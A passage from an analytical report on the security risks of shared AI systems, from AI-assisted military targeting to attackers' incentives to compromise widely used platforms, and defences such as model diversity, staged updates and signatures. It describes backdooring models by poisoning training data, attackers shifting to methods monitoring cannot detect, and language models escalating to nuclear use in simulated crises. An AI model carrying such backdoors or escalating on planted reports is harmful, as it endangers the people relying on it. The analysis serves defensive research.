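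The accounts differ over AI's role in the mistake. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this site was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, because new walls and a separate entrance were visible from space and an internet search would have found the school.

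A Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to AI. According to EconoTimes, it found that Maven's recommendations for the first day included the site, and that some staff trusted those recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also reports that the Pentagon's inquiry found that AI-assisted targeting had contributed, while Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

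These accounts are partly compatible. If the database listed the site as a military facility, Maven could have recommended it while working as designed. This kind of mistake can also happen without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to US strikes in Afghanistan on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in 2021. It is still unclear whether reviewers would have caught the error in Minab with fewer targets and more time.

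The strike is strong evidence that a false record can survive for years and pass several reviews before it leads to a deadly strike. A record planted by an intruder could go undetected in the same way and also lead to deaths. But the strike involved one wrong record among more than 1,000 targets, so it doesn't show that an intruder could corrupt hundreds of strikes at once without anyone noticing.

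Albergotti writes that autonomous weapons may prove safer overall, as with self-driving cars, but warns that automation could multiply deadly errors. So far there is little evidence that AI makes targeting safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased when US forces introduced AI into targeting in Somalia. The US government had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so AI may not have been the cause.

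Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Klare reports that Maven can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. If those reports rely on the same false record, the system could count a destroyed school as a destroyed barracks and would get no signal to rank similar buildings lower.

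### What an attacker might want

An enemy would probably gain most from hiding its own forces. The attack would only have to make the system miss them, and analysts rarely investigate a target that never appears on the list. If Maven would normally find 60 of 100 missile launchers and an intruder reduced that to 30, the number undetected would rise from 40 to 70, which could decide a battle.

But an army can hide a lot of equipment without hacking anything. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Nets and decoys are also cheaper than hacking an enemy's network, and they don't depend on keeping access to it.

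Causing wrongful strikes is a less obvious aim for an attacker, since the victims might be its own civilians. It would gain more if the missiles hit troops allied with its enemy or a neutral country, but even a strike on its own side can benefit it politically. After the Minab strike, the UN mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary about the use of AI.

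An attacker could also slow the system down with decoys. If an analyst needed ten minutes to reject each one, 600 convincing decoys would take up 100 hours of analysts' time. An outage would do more damage, because American forces now rely on AI's speed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites a general who credits AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

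An attacker's easiest aim may be to make commanders distrust the system, because the attacker might only have to claim a break-in. An enemy could announce that it had poisoned Maven and publish a few authentic-looking files. Commanders would then have to choose between using a system that might be compromised and returning to slower methods. Proving the claim false could take a long time. In the Minab case, where nobody suspected an intruder, investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, but officials kept examining the case because the failures went back years, according to KEYT.

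### Why such an attack would be difficult

Military networks are much harder to break into than a hospital vendor's server. The most sensitive ones have no connection to the internet. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told Harper's conference that the department can't use commercial data centres to train models on classified data.

Network separation helps, but it has failed before. In 2008 malicious software from an infected USB stick spread through classified networks at US Central Command, which later ran the Iran campaign. An attacker could also plant a backdoor without entering the network, by poisoning the public text on which developers train general-purpose models before the military installs them. The Israeli security think tank INSS (2026) stresses that people who rely on a poisoned system may never see the original manipulation. Poisoning gives the attacker much less control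 than a break-in would, because the developer may filter out the poisoned text or the Pentagon may change suppliers.

Militaries also rarely rely on a single source of intelligence. In June 2021 ship-tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The tracks were fake, and webcams showed both ships docked in Odesa. An analyst who compared the tracks with the webcam footage would have found the deception in minutes.

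Checking a target against several sources catches an error only if at least one source doesn't share it. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. US officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and that none of the databases they used to check targets had the embassy's current address. In the Minab case, two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked the target with Israel's army, which has its own intelligence on Iran.

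Legal review has a similar weakness. Military lawyers can remove a school from a target list if they know it is a school, but they usually have to rely on the file they are given. An intruder who lowered the file's estimate of civilian deaths could make an unlawful strike look lawful without changing the target.

A stronger objection is that it is hard to steer an error towards a chosen target. Suppose an intruder labels a particular hospital as a military headquarters. To use invented figures, the system might have a 50% chance of proposing the hospital as a target and a 20% chance of then ranking it high enough for a strike, and reviewers might have a 20% chance of missing the error. The intruder would then succeed 2% of the time.

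Labelling 1,000 hospitals and schools this way would cause about 20 wrongful strikes if nobody reacted. But about 100 of the false targets would reach the reviewers, who would reject 80, and commanders would surely stop to investigate long before that. An attacker therefore has to choose between a precise attack on one hospital, which will probably fail, and a broad attack, which people will probably discover. If reviewers had only the false record to go by, as may have happened with Minab, they would miss almost every error, and the chance of hitting the chosen hospital would rise to about 10%.

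For these reasons, a compromise seems more likely to hide enemy forces or undermine trust than to direct a series of strikes.

### Rules for systems that only advise

The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human help. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that it leaves out systems that only recommend targets, on the assumption that these preserve human judgement. They argue that such a system has already shaped the decision by the time it reaches a person.

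They want the directive to make a named person accountable for each AI-assisted attack and to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. They would also require legal reviews of the systems and records of a model's reasoning that people can read. They propose more security research, including realistic tests on "military ranges" and a secure data centre. They also propose better training for operators and commanders, and buying standards that require resistance to manipulation.

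The review requirement would slow targeting. Four ten-minute reviews of each of 1,000 targets would take 667 hours, and commanders adopted Maven largely to save time. Extra reviews also wouldn't catch a false record if every reviewer relied on it. Keeping records seems more useful against an attacker, because investigators could trace which source changed and find the other targets that depended on it. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer, so the records should also include the original data.

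### When a false picture reaches a crisis

A wrongful strike causes a cascade if another country responds to it. The US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 killed three Chinese citizens. Crowds attacked the US embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military talks with the United States, but neither government went further. If an attacker caused a similar strike during a confrontation over Taiwan, the two governments might have much less time to work out what had happened.

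A compromised system could do more damage if leaders used it to decide whether to go to war. The closest precedent is an accident in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live US missile-warning system and screens at several command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and dismissed the warning within minutes.

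The false data reached several command centres at once because they shared a computer system, but the officers could still check sensors that the fault had not affected. A platform that merges all sensor data into one picture is more convenient in ordinary use, but it would remove this protection if officers could no longer see the separate readings or no longer had staff who could interpret them.

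Language models could also have their own tendency to escalate. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. One model was restrained in games without a time limit but much more aggressive in those with a deadline. An attacker could exploit this sensitivity to deadlines without altering the model, by planting a report that the enemy will strike at dawn.

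No lives were at stake in these games, and the models made decisions that real governments reserve for people. The results don't show how often a president would follow such advice. But they suggest that developers should test models that advise on crises by giving them false reports and false deadlines, since a model that gives sensible advice when its information is accurate may not do so when an enemy has supplied some of it.

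## Whether wide use makes a system a more valuable target

The last step of the argument is that a triage platform used by forty hospitals should attract more attacks than a single hospital, because an intruder who takes control of the platform can do far more damage.

This reasoning does not distinguish between the value of a successful attack, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the chance that anyone tries. Wide use nearly always raises the value, but it may lower the chance of success, because a vendor with many customers can pay for better security. More valuable targets are not always attacked more often. Robbers hold up more petrol stations than bank vaults, for example, even though a vault holds much more cash. Whether anyone tries depends on the value and the chance of success, and also on what the attack costs and who might want to make it.

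### When the shared system is the better target

Suppose an attacker can attack either a platform with K users or one user directly, and gains v for each user it reaches. The platform attack costs C and succeeds with probability p. The single attack costs c and succeeds with probability q. The platform is the better target when

pKv − C > qv − c

which is the same as

K > (C − c + qv) / (pv)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each user is worth $1 million to an attacker. An attack on the shared platform costs $5 million and works one time in 20, while an attack on a single user costs $100,000 and works half the time. The single attack then nets $400,000 on average, and the platform is the better target only if it has more than 108 users. If the platform attack costs $500,000 instead, the threshold falls to 18. That drop in cost alone would make a vendor with forty hospitals the better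 target.

This comparison understates the profit from single attacks, though, because an attacker with $5 million could attack 50 hospitals separately and expect to earn $20 million after costs. The platform would need more than 500 users to be a more profitable target.

| Cost of the platform attack | Users needed if the attacker can make only one attack | Users needed if it could spend the same money on single attacks |
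|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 108 | 500 |
| $500,000 | 18 | 50 |

A small team of skilled hackers who can run only one operation at a time is likely to start targeting shared systems much sooner than a gang that can run as many operations as it can pay for.

An attacker may also be unable to exploit every victim it reaches. If a gang can negotiate with only 50 victims, the platform attack earns at most $2.5 million on average, which is less than its $5 million cost no matter how many users the platform has. A saboteur doesn't face this limit if the altered model does the damage by itself.

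### How the threshold depends on the attacker

Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result as Theorem 5.8 of their monograph. In their version, the attacker prefers the shared system when the number of users exceeds

K\* = (C + Π − c + λv) / (λM)

M is the harm that an attack on the shared system does to each user, and v is the harm from a single attack. Both already include the chances of success. The symbol λ measures how much the attacker values harm, and Π is the penalty the attacker expects for attacking something so important, such as a police hunt or retaliation by a government. In the paper's invented example, an attacker who seeks profit and fears the penalty switches to the shared system at 36 users, while one who cares little about the consequences switches at five.

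The same is true in the dollar example. An expected penalty of $10 million raises the threshold from 108 users to 308. For an attacker who ignores costs and penalties, the threshold is only ten, because the platform attack is a tenth as likely to succeed and must reach more than ten times as many users to make up for it.

Nagaraj and Lee assume that the attacker knows how the defender has arranged its systems, has only these two options, and gains the same amount from every extra user. They also assume that the cost of attacking the shared system stays the same as it gains users. This is the most doubtful assumption, because a growing vendor usually spends more on security. In the dollar example, each new user adds $50,000 to the attacker's expected gain. If that user also paid for security that cost the attacker more than $50,000 to defeat, the platform would never become the better target.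 We don't know of any measurements of how attackers' costs grow with a vendor's size.

If the assumptions hold, adding users makes the system more dangerous for each of them. In the earlier result on common shocks, the average harm per user in the worst outcomes stayed the same as more users joined, because the shock had a fixed probability. But an attacker tries harder as the prize grows. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a successful attack does a harm of 1 to each user, and the average harm per user in the worst 5% of outcomes rises from 0.16 with one user to 1.15 with 100. The average stops rising there only because successful attacks already make up all of the worst 5%.

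### Criminals, states and saboteurs

Three kinds of attacker would weigh these costs and gains differently.

| Attacker | What it gains from a shared system | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking criminal | More victims to extort, up to the number it can handle | Attention from police and governments |
| State preparing for conflict | Access it can use on the day it needs it | Losing that access by using it too early, and retaliation |
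| Saboteur | Damage, which grows with every user | Little except the difficulty of the attack |

Attacking a widely used system can draw attention that criminals have some reason to fear. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down. The gang announced that it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and within days it said it was closing. US officials recovered about half of the $4.4 million ransom the company had paid.

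But some criminals attack shared systems anyway. Two months later another gang, REvil, broke into software from Kaseya that IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers. The gang encrypted files at up to 1,500 businesses and demanded $70 million for a key to unlock them all. The gang that attacked Change Healthcare received a $22 million ransom.

A state preparing for war cares more about timing. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by Viasat, an American company. Ukraine's army used the network, but so did many civilians. The attack also cut an energy company's remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

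The categories overlap. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the October 2026 theft from Binance, so a state may also be after money. A state that is nearly immune to arrest has less to fear than an ordinary gang.

Nagaraj and Lee argue in Theorem 5.12 that the attackers least sensitive to cost determine the worst outcomes, even if such attackers are rare. They assume that a successful saboteur does a fixed amount of harm through the shared system, and that profit-seekers attack smaller targets and always do less harm. In their example, 5% of attackers are saboteurs and 80% of the saboteurs succeed, so 4% of outcomes are successful sabotage. The worst 2.5% of outcomes therefore consist entirely of successful sabotage, and making profit-seekers more cautious would not change the average harm in those outcomes.

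This follows almost directly from the assumptions. If criminals sometimes attack shared systems too, as they did at Kaseya and Change Healthcare, their behaviour also affects the worst outcomes. The 5% figure is also invented. If successful sabotage made up only 0.1% of outcomes, it would be a tenth of the worst 1%, and losses to criminals would make up the rest. The theorem is still a useful warning against judging the danger of a shared system by the typical attacker.

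### What two attackers did with a shared supplier

SolarWinds and NotPetya, two of the best-documented attacks through software updates, show that capable attackers compromise suppliers with many customers, although neither attack involved an AI model.

The United States and Britain blame the SolarWinds attack on the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Of the roughly 18,000 organisations that installed the tampered update, the intruders spied on only about 0.6%. Their targets included the US Treasury, where they read emails. Their software waited up to two weeks before contacting them, and they could shut it down permanently on networks that didn't interest them. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools.

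Wide use was valuable to these spies mainly because it gave them a choice of victims. They left most of the 18,000 alone, probably because each extra intrusion could have exposed the others. Compromising the shared supplier was also just one of their methods. The acting head of the US cybersecurity agency said in January 2021 that about 30% of the campaign's known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

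The attackers behind NotPetya used their access to destroy data. In 2017, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, broke into the small company that made M.E.Doc, a program that a large share of Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. By April they had added a backdoor to the program's updates. On 27 June they used it to release malware that looked like ransomware but left victims no practical way to recover their files.

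NotPetya then spread by itself through each company's network, including to offices abroad. It crippled the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Crosignani and colleagues (2023), whose study Nagaraj and Lee cite, found that the infected companies' customers also lost profits, even though the software never touched them. This made the total loss about four times as large as the infected companies' own.

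M.E.Doc was a valuable target because so many Ukrainian companies used it, and it was weakly protected. Ukrainian police said its maker had ignored repeated warnings about its security. Both attacks fit the claim that wide use attracts attackers. But they are famous because they succeeded on a large scale, so they don't show how many attackers considered a shared supplier and chose an easier target.

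### What an attack costs now

The threshold falls as attacks on well-defended systems require fewer resources. Deepfake videos spread once somebody packaged a difficult technique in an app that anyone could use, and in 2019 Comiter expected attacks on AI to spread the same way. AI models can now do much of the work of breaking into a network.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network has stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In April the best model had succeeded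 in only three of ten attempts on an easier network that had a planted route.

The models started on a computer connected to the network, with no password for it. Their only instruction was to take control of the research department's Windows systems and prove it by recovering an administrator's scrambled password. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The cheapest run cost about $50.

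The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Automatic protection was running, but nobody was watching for intruders, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' security features. A faulty router setting let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so in effect they started with a foothold. But they had no internet access or human help, and AISI regards the results as a minimum.

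The $168 is therefore only part of the cost of compromising an AI vendor. An attacker would also have to get a foothold, stay hidden from security staff, and write an altered update that makes the system give believable wrong answers, which might need a doctor's help as well as a hacker's. The tests measured none of these steps, but they do show that one expensive part of the work, finding a way through a carefully built network, can now cost less than a day of an expert's time.

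Real software is still harder to hack in some cases. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards, and only approved users can use the version that refuses fewer hacking requests. Attackers may get similar abilities from models that anyone can download and run. AISI found in 2025 that these models were six to ten months behind the leading ones at hacking. It later measured a smaller gap, but cautions that downloadable models may not match the leading models' most recent jumps in ability.

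Cheaper hacking doesn't necessarily push attackers towards shared systems, because it also makes attacks on individual targets cheaper. Suppose AI cuts both costs in the dollar example to a tenth. An attacker who can make only one attack switches to the platform at about 20 users instead of 108. But for an attacker limited only by money, the threshold stays at 500 users, since the same budget now buys ten times as many attacks on individual targets. That attacker would move towards the platform only if the cost of attacking it fell by a larger proportion than the cost of attacking an individual target.

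Early signs suggest that AI has so far helped attackers more against weak targets than against strong ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but probably not to change their goals (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). On 24 November the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the agency was most concerned about organisations that neglect basic precautions (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). However, the reported rise covers only three months.

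### Whether better defence removes the attraction

Whether an attacker targets a vendor or its customers depends on how much harder the vendor is to attack, and the vendor's size alone is a poor guide to that. M.E.Doc's maker was a small firm with a very large number of users. Change Healthcare was part of one of America's largest companies, but intruders got in through a system protected only by a password.

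Theorem 5.22 in Nagaraj and Lee's monograph gives one reason why even a rich vendor may spend too little on security. Suppose a break-in would cost a vendor $10 million and its customers another $100 million. Lowering the yearly chance of a break-in by one percentage point is worth $100,000 a year to the vendor, but $1.1 million a year to the vendor and its customers combined. A vendor that considers only its own losses will not pay $500,000 for that reduction.

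Nagaraj and Lee extend this to a network of firms that can infect one another, directly or through others. Each firm chooses a level of prevention between 0 and 1, the share of its own risk that it removes, and each further step costs more than the one before. The shortfall between what a firm chooses and what would be best for all of them is

(wλ₀/κ) × R

where w is a firm's loss from a compromise, λ₀ is how often compromises start, κ is how fast the cost of prevention rises, and R is the firm's reach: the number of routes, short and long, by which trouble could travel from it to others, with longer routes counting for less. A firm that can infect nobody has no shortfall. The best-connected firms have the largest.

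In a simulated network of 200 firms with about six outgoing links each, these formulas imply that the average firm removes roughly 13% of its own risk, although 44% would be best for the group. Requiring the better level reduced total expected harm by 39%. The theorem assumes that firms pay nothing for the harm they pass on. Lawsuits, insurance and customers who leave after a break-in would narrow the gap, and a vendor whose business depends on trust may already spend close to the best amount.

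More monitoring could also redirect attackers. In Theorem 5.18, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a method that monitoring can detect and one that it can't. As the defender spends more on monitoring, the detectable method yields less, so the attacker shifts effort to the other. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection increases the worst kind of harm. In their example, the share of effort going into the undetectable method rises from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm it causes rises from 0.15 to 0.40.

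Under the same formulas, however, total harm falls from 1.08 to 0.40, so monitoring removes almost two-thirds of the harm in this example. Monitoring would leave the defender worse off only if each unit of harm from the undetectable method were more than about 3.7 times as bad as a unit from the detectable one. That is possible, because Nagaraj and Lee assume that the undetectable method causes irreversible harm, such as payments that nobody can recover.

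The theorem also assumes that the attacker always spends all its effort and that at least one method escapes all monitoring. In practice, some attackers would give up or choose another victim, and most methods leave some trace. Still, a vendor that watches its network closely but never checks the data that goes into its models should expect a clever attacker to attack through that data.

### Reasons not to attack

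An attacker may depend on the system it wants to break. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil company Rosneft. A government that crashed the world's stock markets would damage its own banks and pension funds, unless its economy was as isolated as North Korea's.

Comiter applies this to states that develop attacks on AI. If a state finds a flaw in a system that it and its allies also use, it has to consider that an enemy could use the same attack against them. That happened with EternalBlue, a tool that leaked from the US National Security Agency and that NotPetya used to spread. But Comiter thinks this risk may restrain states less with AI, because a state gains nothing by holding back if nobody can fix the flaw and the enemy could exploit it anyway. This reasoning applies to inputs that fool a model, but not to a break-in at a vendor, which the vendor can stop once it finds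 the intruder.

Mutual dependence also protects less against a precise attack than against a crude one. Shutting down a cloud service affects everyone who uses it, but an altered model could give wrong answers only in one country or to one company's accounts. Some criminals already spare certain users in a similar way, with ransomware that checks a computer's language settings and leaves Russian speakers alone. The attacker's country may also not use the system at all, since American and Chinese hospitals, for example, rarely share a triage vendor.

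Attackers do risk retaliation, but it has been modest so far. After SolarWinds, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. In 2020 it charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks, and none of them has stood trial. An attack that killed hospital patients might provoke a much harsher response. But a government can't retaliate until it knows that there was an attack and who carried it out, and the errors of a subtly altered model could pass for an ordinary fault for months.

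For many intruders, spying is worth more than sabotage, which usually reveals them and ends their access. An intruder with a 10% risk of discovery each month can expect to collect information for about ten months. Sabotage makes sense only if the damage is worth more to the intruder than that information. An AI vendor's servers could be especially useful to a spy because doctors, traders and officials type their plans and worries into its products.

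This is a good reason to expect spies to leave a compromised platform working, but their access remains dangerous. The White House said in 2021 that the SolarWinds intruders could have disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems. At the start of a war, sabotage becomes much more valuable, and the government behind the intrusion might soon lose its access anyway. An intruder who had only been reading hospitals' records could then start altering their triage ratings.

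### Whether past attacks can settle the question

Most recorded attacks hit small or poorly protected organisations, but there are also far more of these, so a widely used system may still be more likely to be attacked. Suppose a country has a million ordinary firms and 100 shared suppliers, and in one year attackers break into 20,000 of the firms and ten of the suppliers. Ordinary firms then suffer 99.95% of the break-ins, but each supplier is five times as likely to suffer one (10% against 2%). Attack statistics can test whether wide use makes a system a more valuable target only if they include the rate for each kind of target and count failed attempts.

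Even good statistics about ordinary crime would reveal little about rare saboteurs. Nagaraj and Lee add that more years of data would not help, since a saboteur "produces no incidents until it produces the incident". AI platforms also have not been in wide use for long. Even if a platform had a 10% chance of a major attack each year, it would more likely than not go four years without one.

This reply risks excusing any lack of evidence. If attacks on shared systems support the claim and their absence doesn't count against it, nothing can disprove it. But serious attackers usually need time to prepare, and preparation leaves traces that investigators can look for.

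In February 2024 the United States and its allies said that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure companies for at least five years. The group stole little that a spy would want, so officials concluded that it was preparing for sabotage in a future conflict. China denies this. The case supports the idea that some attackers wait before using their access, but it gives less support to the idea that they prefer shared systems, because Volt Typhoon's targets included a small-town electricity and water utility in Massachusetts.

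A stronger example came to light the next month. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a free compression program found in most versions of the Linux operating system. Jia Tan then added a backdoor that could have given access to a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and found the backdoor before it reached most users. Nobody has established who was responsible or what they wanted, but spending two years on an obscure program makes sense only if its wide use was the attraction.

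Vendors could also test this claim. If it is right, when a vendor's customers suddenly double, for example after a merger, serious attempts to break in should rise more than at vendors of similar size whose customer numbers stay the same. The comparison would have to account for growing vendors hiring more security staff, who may discover more of the attempts. AI companies already keep records of attempted intrusions, but they would have to share them with researchers. If careful investigations kept finding intruders at widely used vendors no more often than at comparable firms with few customers, the case for this step would be much weaker and would depend on saboteurs who had not yet begun to prepare.

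## Ways to limit the damage from one compromised system

A vendor that attracts determined attackers should assume that one will eventually get in. It can still limit how many decisions the intruder changes, how many of those decisions lead to actions, and how far the harm spreads. But the bigger choice comes earlier, when customers decide whether to share a system at all.

### One strong system or many weaker ones

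Suppose 1,000 hospitals can either share one triage system with a 1% chance of compromise each year, or each run their own with a 2% chance, because no single hospital can afford equally good security. If a compromise of the shared system reaches every hospital, sharing leads to an average of 10 hospital compromises a year (1% of 1,000) and separate systems lead to 20, so sharing is twice as safe by that measure.

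But the harm varies much more from year to year with the shared system. Nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all 1,000 hospitals give wrong ratings. With separate systems, attackers compromise about 20 hospitals every year. If the break-ins are independent, attackers compromise more than 40 hospitals in only about one year in 50,000.

The table also includes two other arrangements. In the first, the vendor runs ten copies of its system, each serving 100 hospitals, and an intruder has to break into each copy separately. In the second, the hospitals have separate systems that all contain the same software library, which has its own 0.5% chance of compromise.

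| Arrangement | Average hospital compromises a year | Chance of 100 or more in a year | Average in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared system | 10 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Ten separate copies, 1% risk each | 10 | 9.6% | 144 |
| 1,000 separate systems | 20 | Practically zero | 33 |
| 1,000 separate systems with one shared library | 25 | 0.5% | 517 |

The shared system is the better choice for someone who wants the fewest compromises over many years. But a health minister who always needs enough working hospitals to take patients from the compromised ones might reasonably choose separate systems, accepting twice as many compromises to avoid losing all 1,000 hospitals at once. To match the separate systems in the worst 1% of years, the shared system would need a yearly risk of about 0.03%, a sixtieth of the separate systems' risk.

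Separate systems can also lead to less harm on average if harm grows faster than the number of victims. In this example, they do so if a compromise causes more than twice as much damage per hospital when it hits all of them together.

The last row of the table shows the worst outcome for hospitals that paid for independent systems. They have the most compromises on average and still face a real chance of all being compromised at once, because an intruder in the library they share can reach every one of them.

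Two attacks on Microsoft's email products show that a shared system can have far fewer victims than separate ones but a much larger worst case. In early 2021 attackers used newly discovered flaws to break into tens of thousands of Exchange servers that organisations ran on their own computers, while Microsoft's cloud email service was unaffected. The servers all ran the same software, and many owners were slow to install the fix. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the cloud service with a stolen signing key. They read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, but a US government review found that the key could have opened essentially any account on the service.

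By making hacking cheaper, AI has probably strengthened the case for one strong system. If AI doubles the risk to the weaker systems but not to the strong one, the averages become 40 for the weaker systems and 10 for the strong one. One attacker with enough AI agents could also attack all 1,000 hospitals in the same week, so the break-ins would no longer be independent. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 workshop report from CSET, lists unequal resources among its findings, and a small hospital is unlikely ever to have an overnight security team. A shared vendor can also notice a subtle attack much sooner by pooling its customers' records.

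However, a shared system may attract more attackers, and a vendor that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protection. The 1% and 2% figures are also invented. Where a vendor can truly separate its copies, the second row of the table looks like the best compromise. It keeps the vendor's expertise and the lower average, and cuts the worst-case figure by about 85%.

### Several independent models

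A hospital can reduce its dependence on one system by running a second model from another developer and having a nurse reassess every patient the two disagree about. In the earlier example of correlated errors, each model misjudged 5 patients in 100 and both were wrong about 2, so they would disagree about at least 6 in 100, or 12 patients a day in a department that sees 200. The tampered update would add about two more disagreements a day. At five minutes each, the checks would take a nurse about 70 minutes a day.

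That is a modest burden for catching nearly all of the altered ratings. The method fails if both models read the same false guideline or if nurses get used to accepting the first model's rating over the second's. A second model that the hospital keeps only as a spare does not check the first model's ratings.

European supervisors mostly recommend diversity as protection against outages. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the European Central Bank advises financial firms to map their AI and cloud dependencies, arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions, and monitor their models more closely. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms, are also under pressure to use more than one cloud company. Running the same model in two regions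 helps if one data centre fails, but any error planted in the model will be in both copies.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on financial firms' dependence on AI, recommends that firms connect their software to models through a standard interface, so that they can replace one model with another. This makes it cheaper to keep a backup model ready. But all of a firm's requests then pass through the interface, so whoever controls it can alter the answers from every model behind it.

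### Keeping a bad change from reaching everyone

Separating users into groups limits how many of them an intruder can reach. Each group needs its own copy of the system, its own passwords and its own administrators, which costs the vendor money. The separation fails if one employee's account can change every copy, an arrangement that support staff often find convenient.

Reducing the number of links between users can also limit how far harm spreads. In the earlier example with a branching ratio of 1.5, cutting each hospital's links from five to three lowers the ratio to 0.9. A single fault then affects about ten hospitals on average, instead of perhaps more than half the network.

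Cutting the network connections between AI agents may not be enough to contain an outbreak. Nagaraj and Lee add a second route of spread, in which a compromised agent persuades others through the messages it sends them. If persuasion alone can sustain an outbreak, separating the networks won't stop it. For example, two hospitals might run triage agents on separate servers but still have them read each other's referral letters.

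*Staged updates* give the vendor time to notice a fault before it reaches every customer. After a faulty update caused its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike said it would send updates of that kind to a small group of computers first. If the faulty file had gone to only 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

Releasing an update in stages helps less against a subtle fault. Suppose the vendor sends the tampered update to two of the forty departments and waits a week. With only two departments, counting low-urgency ratings would take about three weeks to reveal the problem, so the vendor would miss it and send the update to the other 38.

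Running the old and new versions side by side on the same patients would work better. Over the week, the new version would rate 28 patients with the same kind of chest pain as less urgent than the old version did. An ordinary update changes some ratings too, but a doctor who looked through the differences could spot that pattern. A backdoor set to activate at a later date would still get through. Delaying an update is also risky when it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Vendors therefore need a faster route for emergencies, which an intruder may try to use.

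Digital signatures let customers detect tampering that happens after a file leaves the vendor. The vendor signs the model with a secret key, and the customer's computer refuses any file whose signature doesn't match. Signing is inexpensive, and an open standard for signing AI models has existed since 2025. Vendors can also sign training data, which lets investigators trace a poisoned document to its source.

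Like the fingerprint check described earlier, a signature doesn't reveal anything that went wrong before the vendor signed the file, as happened at SolarWinds. An intruder who steals a signing key can also make valid signatures, as in the Microsoft break-in of 2023.

For ordinary software, two teams can build the program from the same source code and check that the results are identical, which exposes anything an intruder added during the build. This is much harder with a large AI model because repeating the training is very expensive, and tiny differences in how the chips do arithmetic usually produce slightly different weights.

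### Limiting and delaying actions

Hard limits protect people even if nobody notices the attack. In the simulated stock market, an automatic halt and loss limits kept the AI agents from causing crashes. A triage system could require an ECG before any patient with chest pain joins the low-urgency queue. If 5% of patients have chest pain, a department would do ten of these ECGs a day, and the guidelines already require most of them.

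The rule would stop the attack in the triage example, but it would not help patients with sepsis. A hard limit protects only against dangers that somebody thought of, and it may depend on incorrect data. For example, a list of protected sites can keep missiles away from a school only if the school is on the list.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue for limited autonomy in critical infrastructure because AI systems can handle the kinds of uncertainty that appear in their training data but struggle with crises and cascading failures outside it. The argument applies to accidents as well as attacks, because even an uncompromised model is unreliable in those situations.

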